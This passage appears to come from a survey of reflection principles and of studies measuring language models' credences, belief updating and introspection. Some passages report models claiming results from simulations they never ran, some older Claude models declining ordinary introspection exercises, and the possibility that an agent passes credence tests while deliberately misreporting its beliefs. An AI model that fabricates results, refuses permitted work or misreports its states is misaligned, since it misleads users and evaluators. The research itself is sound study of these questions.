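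Other kinds of error don't grow over time. Suppose the agent always makes the best choice by its own lights, but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step. It will never adopt a successor that it considers worse, so the ability to modify itself adds nothing to the worst possible loss. That loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 out of 100 in the first example. Tětek and colleagues also give a constant bound for an agent whose probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε:

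2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

They take this to suggest that self-modification is less dangerous for agents with inaccurate knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. But a constant bound can still be very large, and with the same numbers this one is 99.5 out of 100. The bound is accurate to within a factor of 2, so an agent with an error of one percentage point at each step can lose about half of everything it could have obtained.

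All these results describe the worst case and assume that nobody can correct the agent from outside. They also treat the agent as separate from its environment, so modifying itself has no side effects. Tětek and colleagues suggest investigating whether an agent that knows it makes errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make the same errors when thinking about its own errors.

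### Altered memories

An agent may also change without choosing to. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment can change the agent. If the environment can change the agent's memory, the later self may act on a history that never happened. Its evidence is then not transparent, and if it treats false memories as evidence, its evidence is also false.

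Suppose an agent will see how a fair coin lands, and there is a 10% chance that someone will then reverse its memory of the result. Before the toss, it expects a Brier score of 0.1 if it will be certain of whatever it remembers, and 0.09 if it will be 90% confident. Lower scores are better, so it should choose an update rule that makes it 90% confident, as Gallow's rule also implies.

But once the agent has seen the coin land heads, it would rather make its successor certain of heads, whatever that successor remembers, because the successor would then get a perfect score. So even an agent that was right to choose the 90% rule before the toss may want to replace that rule while its memory is still intact.

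### Revising one's values

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent never wants to change its values, but people often expect to understand theirs better after some thought. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proposes a version of Reflection for such cases. In one of its examples, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. When they think about what they value, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits them both.

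London and Mohseni call this refinement. The agent splits an option A into two more specific versions and decides how much it values each. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities it will assign to the two versions, and let q be the probability it will give to getting the first version if it simply chooses A. Their Refinement Reflection Principle requires

U(A) = Est(q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂),

where U(A) is the agent's present utility for A and Est is its present expectation. The agent may expect to change its mind about A, but not in a direction it can predict.

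Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 10, and no other option is better. She thinks there is an even chance that she will come to value a share with the seeds at 14 and a share with the rind at 6. Otherwise she will value both at 10. If she agrees to divide the orange without refining, she is equally likely to get either share, so she satisfies the principle. If she refines first, she can choose the share she prefers, which she will value at 14 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 12. London and Mohseni prove that refining the best option always has a positive expected value if the agent satisfies the principle and thinks the two versions might differ in utility. When refining has some disutility and the expected gains keep shrinking, the agent should stop once the next expected gain is smaller than the disutility.

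The principle prevents an agent from assigning maximum utility to every outcome, as the hedonistic chess player did, because that change would predictably raise its valuation of any option not already worth the maximum. But the principle doesn't ensure that the later values deserve the agent's trust. Suppose the arborist is about to see an advertisement that will make her value one of the two shares, picked at random, at 14 and the other at 6. She now values both at exactly 10. The principle holds, and by the theorem seeing the advertisement is worth 4, although she gains nothing by her present values.

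The theorem measures the gain by the agent's later values, whereas Value measures it by the agent's present ones. In CLOCK, the same difference arises for beliefs. The agent satisfies the expectation form of Reflection, and after its glimpse it expects to gain 33 cents from its favourite $1 bet, but it always loses that bet. London and Mohseni intend their model to cover only changes that make an agent's existing commitments more precise. An advertisement that changes values at random wouldn't qualify, but their reflection principle can't exclude it without a separate judgement about where the new values came from.

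## What has been measured in language models

So far we have stipulated what an agent's credences are. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and nothing inside it is labelled as a credence. Researchers therefore have to decide what to measure before they can test whether a model updates coherently or knows what it believes.

### Credence, evidence and update

A language model takes in a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. These probabilities could serve as the model's credences, and so could the number it gives when asked how likely a claim is. *BASIL* (2025) calls a probability estimate of the second kind a "belief", and calls the change in that estimate when someone adds evidence to the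 prompt "belief updating".

With either choice, the evidence is the text in the context, and an update is the change in the model's probabilities as that text grows. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout. Training changes how the model will respond to any context, so it is more like rewriting an agent's update rule than giving the agent new evidence.

A language model's possible contexts form a partition, because the model always has exactly one sequence of tokens as input. Its predictions also depend on the sequence itself, not just on whether the claims in it are true. A model that reads "Bonnie lifted cup 1, and it was empty" therefore has the information that the ordinary contestant has and the agent in CUPS lacks. But the model may ignore part of the text or respond to it badly, and the text may not reveal the model's own credences.

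### Reflection as a test of predictions

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a list of data to continue and checked whether they behaved like Bayesian learners. The test relies on the martingale property, which a changing quantity has if its expected later value always equals its present value. Let θₙ be the model's probability, after reading n tosses of a coin, that the next toss will be heads. The property requires

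θₙ = Est(θₙ₊ₖ) for every n and k,

where the expectation covers the tosses that the model itself would generate in between. If we write C(A) for θₙ and C′(A) for θₙ₊ₖ, this is the expectation form of Reflection.

A Bayesian who initially treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely satisfies it. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, her credence that the next toss will be heads is 36/52. Another head would raise it to 37/53 and a tail would lower it to 36/53, so its expected value is

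36/52 × 37/53 + 16/52 × 36/53 = 36/52.

However, Reflection compares two credences in a single proposition, while θₙ and θₙ₊ₖ concern different tosses. If we ask only about the 60th toss, the model can't violate Reflection. Its probability for that toss after 50 tosses is the average of the probabilities it might assign after 59, because the model itself generates the tosses in between. The martingale property also requires the 51st and 60th tosses to have the same probability after 50. This is reasonable when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A violation therefore suggests that the model has a bad rule for predicting such data, not that it can't tell what it has read.

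Falck and colleagues imagine a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If generating some of the missing results changes the model's predictions for the others on average, the model has treated its own output as evidence. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

In their simplest experiment, the models read 50 simulated tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and then generated more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 further tosses. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even over short sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated when the data were short descriptions of patients.

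Falck and colleagues concentrated on short sequences because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps, and a 63% chance in 100. Drift over a long sequence may therefore come from occasional execution errors rather than from a bad rule. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that failing tests like these shows only that a model does not match Bayesian prediction exactly. The model can still predict the data almost as well as a Bayesian would.

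In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly in a single context, and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller if the context began with a few answers the model had given in separate conversations. Further training to make early predictions match later ones also reduced the drift. This training changes the weights, so it effectively gives the model an update rule that comes closer to satisfying Reflection.

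Kim and colleagues aren't sure why the probabilities settle. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. If so, the model gets evidence about its credences by sampling them, like the agents with noisy credences who learn from their own acts.

Satisfying the property doesn't make a model reliable. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run of repeated answers. Starting with five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened from 0.13 to 0.20. A model could also satisfy the property perfectly by never changing its probabilities. Kim and colleagues accept that the property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

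### Reasoning that moves in a predictable direction

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether the credence a model expresses early on predicts how its credence will change as it reasons. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the credence expressed at each stage. They then fitted the equation

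later credence − earlier credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence + error.

The Martingale Score is β₁. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. They ran each model with no special instructions, told to think critically, and told to stick to its initial view. They scored how far a model's initial confidence in a claim predicted the change in that confidence. When a single model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that, at each step, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.9 gains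 about 3 percentage points on one that starts at 0.1. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. This is some evidence that the score detects a real fault, but it doesn't identify the fault. The models may have reasoned in a biased way, or their early statements may have sounded more tentative than their credences were. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations. They agreed fairly well with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but this shows only that GPT-4o and the human raters interpret the text similarly. The models also received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, so the results are little evidence about whether they could recognize it.

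The score also differs from Reflection because He and colleagues average over what actually happened across many questions, whereas Reflection concerns what the agent expects. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in some claims and 0.4 in others, when in fact 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. If it then learns all the answers and conditionalizes, its average credence rises by 0.3 in the first group and falls by 0.3 in the second. It expected no change and satisfied Reflection, but it gets a large positive score only because it was too cautious at the start. But an agent that always raised its credence by 0.1 would violate Reflection and still score zero, because β₀ would account for the whole change.

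Entrenchment may also depend on whether real data arrive. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same score to models that chose a series of biochemical experiments and saw the results. It found that the models' beliefs moved most after the first results, which seemed to overwrite most of their initial beliefs, and it ruled out entrenchment. Another model again inferred the beliefs from the written reasoning.

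### Carrying out Bayes's theorem

Knowing the correct update makes it easier to tell whether a model is using a bad rule or applying a good one badly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a task where a model must identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The model gets prior probabilities, a full description of how each experiment works and the results so far, so its answer should match a posterior that the researchers can calculate.

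When the models had to answer without reasoning, they missed the correct posterior by a wide margin. By the end, their probability for the true class was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian who chose her own experiments. When Filbry and colleagues let the newer models reason, the models matched the correct posterior almost exactly, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The failures without reasoning seem to be execution errors, or the result of a cruder rule that the models use when they can't work through the calculation. They don't show that the models lacked access to the evidence, since the evidence and the weights were the same in both conditions.

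In a harder version, the posterior has no simple formula, so the model needs to run a simulation. The models set up the problem correctly and recognized that they needed to simulate. But without a way to run code, they sometimes failed to carry out this plan and reported results from simulations they had never run. When given access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and did about as well as the Bayesian.

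Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in the models' forecasts by checking rules such as that a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the models gave the related forecasts in separate conversations, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

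This result is relevant to whether models can access their own credences. In a single conversation, the model can read its earlier forecasts and make the next one fit, but in separate conversations it has no record of them. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation of their beliefs. However, a model could also be consistent by adjusting each number to fit the previous ones, even if none of them reflected a credence it already had.

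Incoherence can also come from responding to things that aren't evidence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bookie could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. The profit grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it about tenfold. A model must register an irrelevant detail to react to it, so this error lies in how the model responds to what it has registered.

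Larger models seem to be better at updating their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the updates models made and the updates that Bayes's theorem required. Across five families of models that had received only their initial training on text, the larger and more capable models scored higher. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score.

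### Do decisions fit stated credences?

A model's stated credence might have little to do with how it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked a model for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate context, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

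They make no assumption about what the model wants, and use two conditions that should hold for almost any agent that acts on its stated credence:

- Once we know the stated credence, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is really ill.
- As the stated credence rises, the decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true state from the stated credence alone, and then from the credence and the decision together. The table gives the average improvement across the four tasks.

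| Model | Reduction in squared error from adding the decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The second condition did better. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly violated it, and only on the task about children with fever.

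Yamin and colleagues conclude that the decisions reveal information that the stated credences leave out. The model may be acting on one credence and reporting another, which would be a failure of access to credences. But noise could have the same effect. If the model has a single credence and reads it imprecisely each time, once to state a number and once to make a decision, the decision provides information that the first reading missed. Rounding the stated number would also lose information. Passing both conditions wouldn't prove honesty, since Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its credence.

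The same work includes a test with the form of Reflection. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, the probability of each possible value of another fact about the patient, and the probability of the condition given each value. They then checked whether the probabilities given each value, weighted by how likely the model considered that value, averaged to the model's present probability of the condition. The models were usually less consistent in this way than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Those that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well here, since an agent can act faithfully on credences that are inconsistent with each other.

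Other studies reach mixed conclusions about how well stated credences reflect a model's beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single hidden number for each case can explain a model's responses to many different questions about it, and finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measurements of this number, especially for highly capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs that models state during strategic games with beliefs estimated from their internal states. In early rounds, the internal beliefs changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated ones. This suggests that the models updated their credences but reported them inaccurately, though that conclusion depends on how beliefs are estimated from internal states. Yamin and colleagues warn that common methods need labelled examples, which add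 outside information, so the estimates may not be the model's own beliefs.

### Detecting a concept in one's own activations

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can detect its own internal states. Earlier studies found that models can, to some extent, predict their own behaviour and judge what they know. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that most of these studies didn't examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A model could predict its own behaviour accurately from what it has learned about language models in general, without privileged access to its own states. One could check this by testing whether a different model with the same information predicts its behaviour equally well.

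Lindsey instead changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he records the model's activations as it is about to respond to "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average for other words. He then adds this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. A trial counts as a success only if the model answers yes, identifies the concept and remains coherent. It must also report the injection before it mentions the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from what it had already written.

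Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and location for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. The model might have claimed detection only as a way to bring up the word, so Lindsey also gave it the option of talking about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

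These results have the lopsided pattern of COIN, where the agent learns something in one case and nothing in the other. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which states that half of the trials involve an injection. At those odds, if every unsuccessful trial counts as a "no", a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 1/2 to 4/9. A "yes" is much more informative. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm can't rule out, a "yes" would be right about 87% of the time.

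In some failures, the injected concept influences the answer but the model doesn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. A reader could identify the concept from that answer, even though the model didn't report it. Such a denial doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks access to the state, because some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises like this. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes did better, although several also raised many false alarms.

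Another experiment, relevant to execution errors, tests whether a model can tell that an output wasn't its own choice. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it had been the model's response, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to call the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for that word into the activations from before the response, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

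This suggests that the model compares the output with its earlier internal state, and that someone who alters that state can fool it. A model whose state has been altered is in the same position as an agent with an altered memory.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate and caused by that state, and the causal path must not run through the model's own output. The model must also represent the state internally as its own, rather than just put it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last criterion, and he stresses that the mechanism could be shallow and specialized. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

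Even a model that met all four criteria for injected concepts might not know its own credences. Noticing an unexpected pattern for "dust" differs from noticing that one's credence in rain is 0.7, and a model could do both without knowing whether its evidence supports that credence. A closer test would be to change a model's probability for a claim without changing the text in its context, then check whether its stated credence and its bets moved by the same amount.
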